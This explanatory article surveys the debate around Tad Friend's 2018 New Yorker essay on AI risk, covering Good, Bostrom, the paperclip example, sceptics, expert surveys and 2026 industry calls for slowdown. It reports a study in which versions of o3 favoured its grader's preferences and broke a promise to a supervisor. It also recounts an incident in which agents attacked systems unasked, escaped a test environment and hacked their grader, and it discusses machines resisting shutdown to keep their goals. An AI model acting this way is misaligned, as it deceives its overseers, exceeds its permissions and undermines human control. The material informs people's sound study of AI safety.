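# Tad Friend's 2018 New Yorker essay "How Frightened Should We Be of A.I.?"

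## What is the essay, and how was it received?

"How Frightened Should We Be of A.I.?" is a long essay by the American journalist Tad Friend, published in The New Yorker in May 2018. It is about artificial intelligence as capable as a human at any mental task, which did not exist at the time, and the danger it might pose to human survival. Friend surveyed opinions ranging from the fear that it could end the species to the view that such fears are misplaced. The magazine ran the essay under the section heading "Dept. of Speculation".

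The account below is based on what other people wrote about the essay, its author and the debate, not on the essay itself, so it does not include a full list of the people Friend quotes or a close reading of how he frames them.

### The author

Friend has been a staff writer at The New Yorker since 1998 and writes its "Letter from California". In The Politic's *Interview with Tad Friend, Staff Writer for The New Yorker*, from about the time of the essay, he said he liked covering a place instead of a subject because it kept the work fresh. He came to AI as a generalist. Dartmouth's short biography, *Tad Friend*, lists his pieces on artificial intelligence beside others on plant-based meat and the scientific quest for immortality. But he knew the industry, and had already profiled the investor Marc Andreessen, as well as Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who both helped found the AI company OpenAI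 in 2015.

Friend told The Politic that he may spend four or five months reporting a very long story and another month writing it, and that he does not feel able to start writing until he is fully confident of what he is asserting. While reporting on Andreessen, he spent the first week mystified by the acronyms and jargon, and asked people to slow down. He also said he had lost faith in the objective stance in journalism, and prefers a middle position in which the writer occasionally stands in for the reader and reports a reaction. The interview does not discuss the AI essay directly, so it is evidence only of his habits, but a survey by a writer with those habits is probably not a neutral tally of expert opinion.

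In Friend's theory of structure, a story should raise a question that the writer ideally never states. This essay's headline states the question, though editors often write headlines. Friend also joked that he was looking forward to an AI that could write a bad first draft for him to fix, picking out the 85 good details and throwing away the 500 bad ones. Chatbots that could at least attempt this became available to the public in late 2022.

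### Four terms

Four terms are central to the debate that Friend surveyed. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, means AI that matches human ability across the full range of cognitive tasks. By this definition, a program that beats every human at chess but can do nothing else is no closer to AGI than a pocket calculator.

Superintelligence is the next step beyond AGI, an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. The idea is much older than the software. *The rise of super-emotional intelligence* traces it from the "ultraintelligent machine" of the British statistician I. J. Good, through the work of Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, to a 2025 public statement that called for a moratorium on building superintelligence. AGI and superintelligence are easy to confuse, but much of the argument is about the difference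 between them. Someone can think that human-level AI is coming and still doubt that it would lead quickly, or at all, to superintelligence.

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A war that kills millions is a catastrophe, but not an existential one if civilisation recovers. *Extinction of the human species* describes three ways AI might cause a global catastrophe. People might use it to fight more destructive wars, or it might speed up other dangerous sciences, such as biotechnology, faster than anyone can understand or govern them. In the third, which is the most discussed and the most directly tied to extinction, people build an AGI that can plan better than they can, and then lose control of it. Without hating anyone, such a system might treat human oversight as an obstacle to its task, or alter the Earth's environment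 on a large scale because it is indifferent to whether humans survive.

The proposed remedy is *alignment*, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. Jessica Dai's *The Artificiality of Alignment*, published in The Gradient, collects two definitions from inside the field. Bostrom told The New York Times that the aim is for AI systems to be aligned with what the people building them are trying to achieve. Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's alignment team, proposed a narrower definition in 2018, the year of Friend's essay. He said an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. By this definition, a system can be aligned even if it makes honest mistakes, but not if it has aims of its own, however competent it is.

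Dai's objection is that both versions ignore the question of whose wishes count. A person may want something terrible, or people may disagree so that nobody knows quite what is wanted. Dai also describes what the word came to mean in practice once companies were selling chatbots. Developers start with a model that has learned from a great deal of text and can answer questions, but its answers may be obscene. The model produces two answers to the same request, and a person (for OpenAI's ChatGPT) or another AI system (for Anthropic's Claude) picks the one that is more helpful, harmless and honest. A second model learns from many such choices to predict which answer would be picked, and the developers use its predictions to adjust the first. Dai compares this to a focus group, and thinks it works well for making a chatbot sound right but doubts that it would prevent a catastrophe. When Dai asked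 ChatGPT and Claude to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M, both invented a shy, diligent girl called Mei. Dai argued that training had taught the models not to use slurs without removing the underlying stereotypes. Two answers from two early chatbots can't show how common the problem is, but people worried about extinction also distinguish between polite output and sound goals.

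The four terms together summarise the case for worry, which is that AGI arrives, superintelligence follows, its alignment fails, and the result is an existential catastrophe. Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky are the best-known defenders of this argument, and the sceptics dispute different steps in it.

### The response in 2018

The few documented reactions to Friend's essay are favorable. Stephen Hsu, a physicist who keeps a widely read blog, called it "a good long read" in May 2018 and pointed out its "Dept. of Speculation" heading. In June, the biologist Deric Bownds, who blogs about mind and brain, called it "fascinating". He noted that Friend drew on several recent books and used AI as a way of asking what makes us human.

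Both men were scientists recommending an article to their readers. The people whose worries Friend was describing held much of their discussion on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded, and two records of it survive from that fortnight. One is Rohin Shah's weekly digest of alignment research. *The Alignment Newsletter #6* (Shah, 2018), published on 14 May, does not mention the essay. Its lead item is a forum member's experience with "debate", a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue opposing sides of a question before a human judge. It also includes an open question from Christiano about whether training could produce, somewhere inside an AI system, a part that pursues a goal of its own. The issue carries some general news, including a self-driving car service in Frisco, Texas, and a call by US senators for a new commission to help the country stay ahead of China in AI, but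 it is plainly meant for researchers.

The other record is a list of LessWrong posts from 6 to 15 May on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading the forum. Friend's essay is not among its roughly fifty entries. The list does link to an article on AI in The Atlantic by Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, which got 17 points from voters and 12 comments. It also includes a two-part rebuttal of what the psychologist Steven Pinker, a prominent sceptic, had written about existential threats. The forum's members therefore did notice what outsiders published on the subject, but they gave more points to their own discussions. Advice for junior researchers worried about existential risk got 120 points, and an essay on norms of argument got 170.

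The essay's absence from one newsletter and one ten-day list of posts is weak evidence that this community ignored it. The list shows only separate posts, not links in comments, and neither record covers private conversation or other websites.

### The magazine's later articles

Friend wrote the essay before AI became a daily news story, but Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz had already analysed 30 years of AI coverage in The New York Times. They found growing concern about losing control of AI alongside hopes for its use in fields such as healthcare, according to *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026). Coverage changed more after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) measured this change by counting "frames", the stock situations that particular words call to mind. The share of language framing AI news as a warning grew much larger. Mentions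 of risky situations also grew more than mentions of people or things being at risk, which fits the study's finding that journalists wrote more often of "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without saying what the danger was. Only about 48 per cent of the risky-situation passages tied the risk directly to AI, so the counts are a rough guide to the mood and cannot show what reporters believed.

Reactions from people concerned about AI are better documented for The New Yorker's later articles on the subject. In May 2023 it published "Can We Stop Runaway A.I.?" by Matthew Hutson, whom WhoWhatWhy's podcast introduced as a contributing writer at the magazine with a background in cognitive neuroscience. A LessWrong member summarised the article in a post called *AI Alignment in The New Yorker*. According to the post, Hutson explained alignment and asked whether the "Singularity", a point at which machine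 intelligence runs away from human control, might be near and whether it was inevitable. The LessWrong member had read the magazine long before she got into AI safety, and she considered how the article would have affected her as a philosophy student in New York who knew nothing of the field. It named a couple of important figures but did not point to LessWrong or other sources she would have looked up, and she doubted that it would have changed her research interests.

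General readers were less earnest. In a thread on the discussion site MetaFilter with the same title as the article, *Can We Stop Runaway A.I.?* (2023), one commenter turned the problem of giving a machine exact instructions into a sketch about ordering a cup of tea. Another did not understand why anyone was so determined to build something that would get rid of humans. A third wrote that the problem was management and ownership, not technology, and insulted The New Yorker.

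Dai objected more sharply, in The Gradient, that The New Yorker had uncritically used the word "foom", slang for a sudden leap from ordinary to superhuman AI. Dai took this as a sign that credulous coverage of existential risk had reached the mainstream, but did not name the article. Dai argued that frightening stories work as advertising, because readers who believe AI could destroy the world will also believe it is good enough to be trusted with important decisions, which benefits the companies selling it. That may well happen with some readers, but it doesn't show whether the danger is real, since a true warning can also be good publicity.

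The magazine's next major article was received more warmly. Marantz (2024), in *Among the AI Doomsayers*, covered AI safety and two movements close to it: rationalism, the culture around LessWrong, and effective altruism, whose followers try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. Agustín Covarrubias recommended the article to fellow effective altruists the day it came out, 11 March 2024, in a post also titled *Among the A.I. Doomsayers*. Covarrubias (2024) called it "surprisingly good" and found it honest, balanced and even funny. Covarrubias thought Marantz took no position on AI safety but showed it in a good light. The word "surprisingly" suggests that people in that community had come to expect worse from magazines.

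Paul Crowley, who appears in the article, was less content and published a response. By Covarrubias's summary, most of his concerns were that Marantz focused on the people he had interviewed at the expense of the ideas they were discussing. That is a natural complaint from anyone who thinks the arguments are sound and the world needs to hear them, but magazine profiles put people before ideas, as does much of Friend's own writing. He told The Politic that his favourite stories centre on one person, with that person's activity and the wider world layered around them like Russian dolls. The AI essay may have been an exception. Bownds's remark about the recent books suggests that Friend relied on published arguments more than a profile writer usually does, though a single comment on a blog is slim evidence.

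## Why did some thinkers fear artificial general intelligence?

The argument that worried people in 2018 began with I. J. Good, who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's codebreaking team during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

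Good expected that building such a machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, or of human thought. The systems of the 2020s instead learned from huge quantities of text, but his argument does not depend on how the first machine is built. It does depend on how much each redesign improves the machine. Suppose a machine scores 100 on some scale of ability and its first redesign adds 10 points. If every later redesign adds half as much as the one before, the score never passes 120. If each adds one and a half times as much as the one before, the score rises faster and faster until it reaches some physical limit. We can't tell from Good's definition which of these to expect.

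In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky started from Good's paragraph and treated the intelligence explosion as a question about returns on investment, in which a system uses its intelligence to become more intelligent. He called this an open problem but had no doubt that it was dangerous. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues restated Good's idea as a possible catastrophe and described an institute that aimed to make it less likely.

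In a draft chapter for a book on global catastrophic risks, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. One way to do this is to imagine that a machine's mind is like a human's. Yudkowsky illustrated this with the old pulp magazine cover on which a bug-eyed alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and did not consider whether an alien would. People make the same mistake if they assume that a very intelligent machine would be kind or cruel, or that it would crave power.

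### Intelligence and goals

Nick Bostrom turned these ideas into claims that people could debate one at a time. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) considered an agent that pursues a goal, and used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to achieve ends. His *orthogonality thesis* was that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that the agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom allowed a few exceptions. A very simple system may not be able to have complicated motives, and a highly intelligent system that urgently wants to be stupid might soon lose its intelligence.

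Bostrom argued that a highly intelligent machine would not necessarily work out what is right and then do it. He cited David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire, but he did not rely on it. Even if there are moral facts that motivate everyone who fully understands them, a machine could be superb at planning and still lack whatever it takes to understand them. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his own pain on every day except future Tuesdays, and who may be irrational but could still be an excellent planner.

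This reply works partly because Bostrom's definition of intelligence excludes moral insight. That exclusion seems fair, since a hostile machine would be dangerous because of its ability to plan, but it also makes the thesis quite modest. The thesis is about which minds could exist, and offers little evidence about which ones companies are likely to build. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defended a narrower version. He began by arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both as impractical theoretical models and as real machines.

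The second claim, *instrumental convergence*, is that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones. Bostrom listed five: staying in existence, keeping their present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving their technology and gaining resources. None of them requires anything like an emotion. Bostrom remarked that people fill out tax returns without having a drive to, because not filing would interfere with other things they want.

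Bostrom also gave exceptions. An agent might change its own goals so that others could trust it to keep a bargain. More intelligence isn't always worth the resources it requires, and he cited the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. The prediction that a superintelligence would gather resources without limit is strongest when it has no serious rivals and can expand with little effort. With competitors of similar power, Bostrom wrote, the strategic considerations are more complicated, in ways that people do not yet fully understand.

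### The paperclip example

The best-known illustration is a manufacturer's machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. According to the orthogonality thesis, the machine can become extremely intelligent without ever seeing its goal as pointless. At first it is weaker than its owners, and the best way to get more paperclips is to run the factory well and do as they ask, so it seems profitable and obedient to them.

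A machine built to make as many paperclips as possible makes none if its owners switch it off, and fewer if they give it a different goal, so it has a reason to prevent both. It also has a reason to acquire money, metal, energy and computers, and to improve its own design. If it improves quickly, its owners may have very little time to intervene after the first sign of trouble. By then people are a possible threat to paperclip production, and they are also made of matter the machine could use. Bostrom made the same point about a machine that calculates digits of pi. It would cooperate with people for as long as that produced the most digits, and turn on them as soon as it expected to produce more without them. A machine's good behaviour while it is weak is therefore poor evidence of how it will behave once it is strong.

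A more modest goal may not help. In a footnote, Bostrom considered a machine that has to make only 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to keep checking that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check is worth less than the last, but a machine that maximises its expected success, with no penalty for extra effort, has no reason to stop. A designer could presumably penalise effort or specify when the job is done, so the example is a warning about one kind of agent, not every machine with a task.

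People often tell the paperclip story as one about a badly worded order, in which someone asks for paperclips and the machine takes the request too literally. Yudkowsky and others object that this misses the original problem: nobody knows how to give a system a chosen goal, however carefully they word it. On their reading, the paperclips stand for whatever worthless thing the machine happens to pursue. Bostrom's 2012 paper offers some support for each side. It contains no careless order, and in a footnote Bostrom warns that it might not be easy in practice to give a superintelligence a particular goal, even for people who knew how to build one. But he also considers designers who succeed in setting the goal they want, and suggests that a simple goal like paperclips would be easier to build in than human values. The example is older than the paper, so the paper cannot settle what the example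 originally meant.

The dispute matters because the two versions need different solutions. A machine that understands what people mean will solve a problem of wording, and chatbots are already fairly good at that. But if the trouble is in setting the goal, a machine could understand what people meant and still pursue something else.

### How the steps fit together

The orthogonality thesis and the intelligence explosion are independent. A machine with humane goals might improve itself at enormous speed, and one with worthless goals might never become more intelligent than a person. Instrumental convergence does not depend on either idea, since a benevolent machine would also have reasons to keep running and gather resources. It does require an agent whose goals extend into the future, because a program whose only goal is to answer one question has no reason to stay switched on afterward.

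The argument that people are in danger depends on three assumptions: a machine pursues long-term goals, those goals leave people out, and the machine has enough power to defeat any attempt to stop it. An intelligence explosion is one way for a machine to get that power, but the power might also build up over decades or be spread across many machines. Without the sudden growth of an explosion, people could watch weaker systems go wrong and correct their methods. Refuting the explosion would therefore weaken the case for worry but not end it, whereas showing that advanced AI will not pursue long-term goals would remove most of it. Critics of the argument include Steven Pinker and the science writer Michael Shermer.

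### An experiment on learned goals

In 2018 these fears were mostly philosophical. By 2026 researchers could test some of them on commercial systems, most easily the fear that training might not give a system the goal its developers intended. Companies train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. A model trained this way may learn to do what its developers want or whatever the grader rewards, and its behavior looks the same in either case as long as the grader rewards the right things.

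In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart. The researchers, who were from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, changed what a model believed about its grader and observed whether its behaviour changed too. To change the belief, they trained the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, that treated a claim about what the grader liked as fact. Simply telling the model might not have worked, because it could have disbelieved the claim or recognised a test.

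They made two copies of each model. One learned from the documents that the grader preferred a certain style of computer code, A, while another party, such as users or OpenAI's leaders, preferred the opposite style, B. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure of "reward-seeking" was the difference in how often the two copies wrote in style A:

gap = rate of A (grader prefers A, leaders prefer B) − rate of A (grader prefers B, leaders prefer A)

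A positive gap means the model follows the grader's taste over users' taste. The conflict between the grader and users is essential, because a model that had read only about the grader's taste might assume that users shared it and write in style A to please them.

The team applied this to four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from different points in a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew as training went on, while conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less. The trend was clear on some tasks and mixed on others.

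A second experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its work. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that a late version of o3 broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. When it believed the reverse, it broke the promise 9 per cent of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

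The late version was already breaking the promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it saw any of the documents, so this was not an honest model that learned to lie. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty led it to mostly keep its word, even though it also believed that the company's leaders would rather it finished the task.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues tried it on models whose loyalties they already knew. It usually identified the right party, although a model trained to please users scored as slightly favoring the grader in three of four sets of tasks. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety group, had trained to cheat on coding tests. The average gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

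This is good evidence that people do not yet know how to give a system a chosen goal. The developers wanted a model that solved problems, but to some degree they got one that tracked what its grader rewarded, and more so as training continued. It also fits Yudkowsky's reading of the paperclip story better than the popular one, since nobody had given o3 a badly worded order to please graders.

The study provides much weaker evidence about catastrophe. Its results come from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the versions tested had not had the safety training that companies normally give models before release. The researchers treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task, not as a fixed trait. Their measure also does not distinguish pursuing the grader's approval for its own sake from pursuing it to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding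 modification. Only the second would be an example of instrumental convergence. The study did not measure whether o3 would resist shutdown or gather resources.

### The heads of the AI companies

Many of the people building the technology now share the concern. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development. The dilemma in the headline is that no company can slow down alone without losing ground to its rivals. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quoted Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who believed that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up responsibly at full speed for much longer.

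On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown. The first of his two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly able to help build their successors. This is an early stage of the process Good described. A few months of faster progress do not show that each round of improvement will be bigger than the last, but in 2018 there was no such process to observe.

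His second reason was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By Amodei's account, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the grader evaluating them. The self-sacrifice is consistent with Bostrom's argument, because he had written that for software, which can copy itself, preserving the goal may matter more than preserving any one copy. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. This is one well-informed person's forecast, and the disaster he describes would cost hundreds of billions of dollars but fall well short of extinction.

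*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that three of his rivals backed him the same day. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, thought the direction was correct but the details needed work. None of these statements endorses Bostrom's whole argument, and a person could support a slowdown only because they fear cyberattacks.

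Others doubted their motives. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their call was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies they are supposed to restrain. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The suspicion is reasonable but fits Altman less well, since he had just said that OpenAI had too much safety work to do to go public that year.

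In November, Amodei (2026) went into more detail in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside companies, along with limits on how fast AI can improve itself and on the overall pace of development. He rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also argued that the chance of disaster depends heavily on how carefully developers train, inspect and restrain their systems, rather than being fixed like the odds in a roll of dice.

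Amodei does not accept the older argument in full. He has described the idea that a dangerous AI would fixate on a single narrow goal as a hidden assumption. In a LessWrong discussion, *on the adolescence of technology*, a commenter replied that this was a carefully argued conclusion, not an assumption. In Bostrom's 2012 paper, the idea is closer to an illustration. His examples were machines with one simple goal, but he claimed that instrumental convergence holds for a wide range of goals.

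Some of the people most worried about AI thought Amodei's plan was far too weak. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Amodei asserted, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Anthropic's first step was to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research to make future models more capable. In *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, Parekh (2026) noted that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic was also delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

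In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) was nearly speechless at the 14 days. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog, somewhere near the Grand Canyon, and had taken Amodei's September essay as a proposal to slow to about 50. After reading the second essay, he changed that figure to 85, and he thinks the only safe option is to stop the car.

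## What did the sceptics answer, and how do their arguments stand now?

Häggström's comparison assumes there is a canyon somewhere in the fog. In the years around Friend's essay, sceptics doubted this for different reasons. Some argued that a machine could be brilliant without wanting power. Others thought AGI was impossible or too remote to be worth worrying about, and still others expected it to come slowly enough for engineers to make it safe. These arguments don't depend on each other, and some have held up better than the rest.

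### Intelligence without ambition

Pinker's 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* makes the best case that intelligence brings no wish to dominate. He defined intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and pointed out that this definition doesn't specify the goal. People combine reasoning with a desire to beat rivals and accumulate resources because natural selection, a competitive process, produced both. Engineers don't need to reproduce that combination in machines. Shermer had made the same case in his March 2017 Scientific American column, *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*. He added that a machine that "wants" something must have emotions and, borrowing an idea from the science writer Michael Chorost, that people could then punish it for behaving badly.

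Pinker's premise is very close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, since both men separate goals from intelligence. But Pinker sees no reason for a machine to seek power unless someone builds in the desire, while Bostrom expects many machines to seek it as a means to other goals.

In *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Torres (2017) gave Bostrom's side of the argument in reply to a longer article by Shermer. Torres argued that a superintelligence could harm people without hating them, just as builders destroy ant colonies because they want the land and are far more powerful than the ants. A machine could also do damage without having feelings, as a bulldozer would if someone wedged its throttle forward. Torres also warned that getting a machine's values mostly right may not be enough, just as dialling nine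 of a phone number's ten digits correctly does not reach someone 90 per cent similar to the person intended.

The bulldozer comparison is enough to answer Shermer's point about emotions. The ant comparison is less convincing, because ants did not design the builders, test them or decide which tools to give them. Pinker thought that without human cooperation even a power-hungry machine would be "an impotent brain in a vat", since it would need people to make its processors and keep them running. AI still depends on people for its hardware, but it is not well isolated, because millions of software developers now use AI agents that act on computers for them.

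Pinker also called the paperclip story self-refuting, because it requires people who are clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of everything without testing it. It also requires a machine that can rewire brains but can't work out what people meant by a request. He wrote that understanding a speaker's intentions and balancing conflicting goals are part of intelligence.

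This argument works well against the popular version of the story, in which the machine takes a badly worded order literally. It does not address the version in which the machine understands the order perfectly but pursues something else, and OpenAI's o3 has since behaved a little like that. In the experiment by Højmark and colleagues, a late version of the model usually broke a promise even though it believed OpenAI's leaders wanted it kept.

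Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, defended a position like Pinker's in the summer of 2026. In *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion, he argued that computers have no goals except those people give them. His evidence was the Hugging Face incident, which had alarmed Amodei. By Kaplan's account, OpenAI had disabled the model's safeguards and told it to attempt advanced hacking. The model broke out of its test environment and used flaws in both companies' systems to cheat on the evaluation. It then finished its task, reported the results and did nothing else.

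Kaplan is right that nothing here looks like a machine with plans of its own, but Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on one. Even without ambitions of its own, the system broke into Hugging Face's computers because this helped with an assigned task. It was gaining access as a means to an end, on a small scale.

### Impossible, or too far off to matter

In *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L* (2015), the philosopher Luciano Floridi made fun of both the believers in superintelligence and the people who insist that computers can never think. He held that true AI is "not logically impossible" but "utterly implausible", because nobody had any idea how to begin engineering it. He agreed that people would be in deep trouble if a superintelligence appeared, but added that they would be in deeper trouble if the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse did,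 and nobody prepares for that. He also thought the worry was a luxury of rich countries and drew attention away from famine, poverty and environmental disaster.

Floridi bet that no program would win the gold medal of the Loebner Prize before 16 July 2018, and promised to eat a plateful of aubergine, which he hates, if one did. The prize was a contest based on Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. The deadline fell two months after Friend's essay came out, and no program won. Floridi's *Should we be afraid of AI?* (2016) gives Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, as its example of the state of the art. Tay began praising Hitler after Twitter users sent it nasty messages, and Microsoft withdrew it after 16 hours.

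He was no less sure a few years later. Floridi (2022), in *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*, wrote that smart technologies have the intelligence of an abacus, which is zero, and that adding zeros never gets you anywhere. He asked for something in computer science that made superintelligence even remotely plausible. ChatGPT came out that November. His other main idea was that AI separates agency from intelligence, so that machines do more and more things successfully while understanding nothing. This idea has lasted better, but it undermines his reassurance. People who fear AI are afraid of what it might do, and if a machine can act very effectively without intelligence in Floridi's sense, it can also do harm without it.

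François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, wrote an essay calling the intelligence explosion impossible. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was "profoundly annoyed" by it, replied in *Quickies*, a blog post of December 2017. Chollet cited the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which says that no search method beats brute force on random problems. Aaronson thought this trivial, and it is hard to see how it helps Chollet, since real problems have patterns that human brains already exploit. Chollet also argued that most intelligence resides in culture instead of individuals, and that the achievements of extremely intelligent people are not as exceptional as their intelligence. Aaronson answered the last point by naming von Neumann, Newton and Einstein.

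Aaronson found some valuable criticism in the essay but nothing close to a proof of impossibility, which must meet a strict standard in computer science. He was equally unimpressed by the near-certainty of people on the other side, such as the futurist Ray Kurzweil. He had also become more worried, because known methods had worked far better than he expected once researchers ran them on faster computers with more data.

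A more modest version of Chollet's case is stronger. In the interview *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he argued that self-improving systems run into bottlenecks, and that science takes ever more people and produces ever more papers without progressing exponentially. Kaplan made a similar point with a web browser. A programmer might cut its loading time from ten seconds to one and then to a tenth, but no improvement will make it fetch a page before the user asks. Floridi cited a joke in The Economist, which projected from the growth in farmed turkeys' size since 1929 that they would be as big as people in 150 years. These arguments support the view that growth must stop somewhere, but we can't tell from them whether AI will stop below human ability or far above it.

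### The quarrel over two surveys

If AGI is possible, its distance becomes the issue, and in 2016 two groups of researchers argued over what AI scientists believed about that. In March the AAAI, a scientific society for AI, sent a single question to 193 of its fellows on behalf of Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records that the question gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it. Eighty fellows replied:

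| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the result in MIT Technology Review, where the headline was that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He considered anything more than 25 years away to be beyond the foreseeable horizon, so he took the result to mean that more than nine in ten fellows saw no present cause for alarm.

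The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell objected in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, pointing out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell was one of the fellows who had answered "more than 25 years", and was surprised to be counted among the unworried. Bostrom's survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers had asked about danger, and more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" for humanity. The surveys hardly conflict on timing, because more than half of Bostrom's respondents also thought human-level AI would take at least 25 years to become as likely as not.

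Dafoe and Russell were right about what the two questions could show, but their own figure is weaker than it looks because it combines extinction with outcomes that are merely bad on balance. It therefore does not show how many researchers feared the worst. Their better argument, which does not depend on a survey, is that a danger can deserve attention even when it is decades away, as with the worst effects of climate change. Bostrom had expressly said that his case did not depend on a breakthrough being near. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) had already argued for early research because making such systems safe might itself take several decades. Its two writers expected human-level machines later than most AI scientists did.

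Dafoe and Russell also recalled that in September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed energy from atoms as "moonshine", and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction within 24 hours. One expert's mistake doesn't show which other dismissals are wrong, as Floridi would have pointed out. In his reply, Etzioni apologized for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He still thought that claims about risk should rest on data, and left the remaining differences for time to settle.

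### Timing in 2026

Chollet's later work provides evidence about when AGI might arrive. He co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the foundation's test, a set of small puzzle games that are new to the player. The player sees a grid of coloured squares, can use a few keys and a click, and receives no instructions or explanation of how to win. The score depends on how many moves the player needs compared with people, so blind trial and error scores badly. Human testers could solve all the games, but in March 2026 the leading AI systems scored below 1 per cent.

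The foundation took this as a sign that AI was still well short of AGI. It thought models reasoned well only in fields where they had enough knowledge and where a computer could check their answers exactly. Eight months later the gap had mostly closed. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) quotes the foundation's scores for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which were 100 per cent with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent with the standard one. His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, from the same month, reports 79 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with the standard setup.

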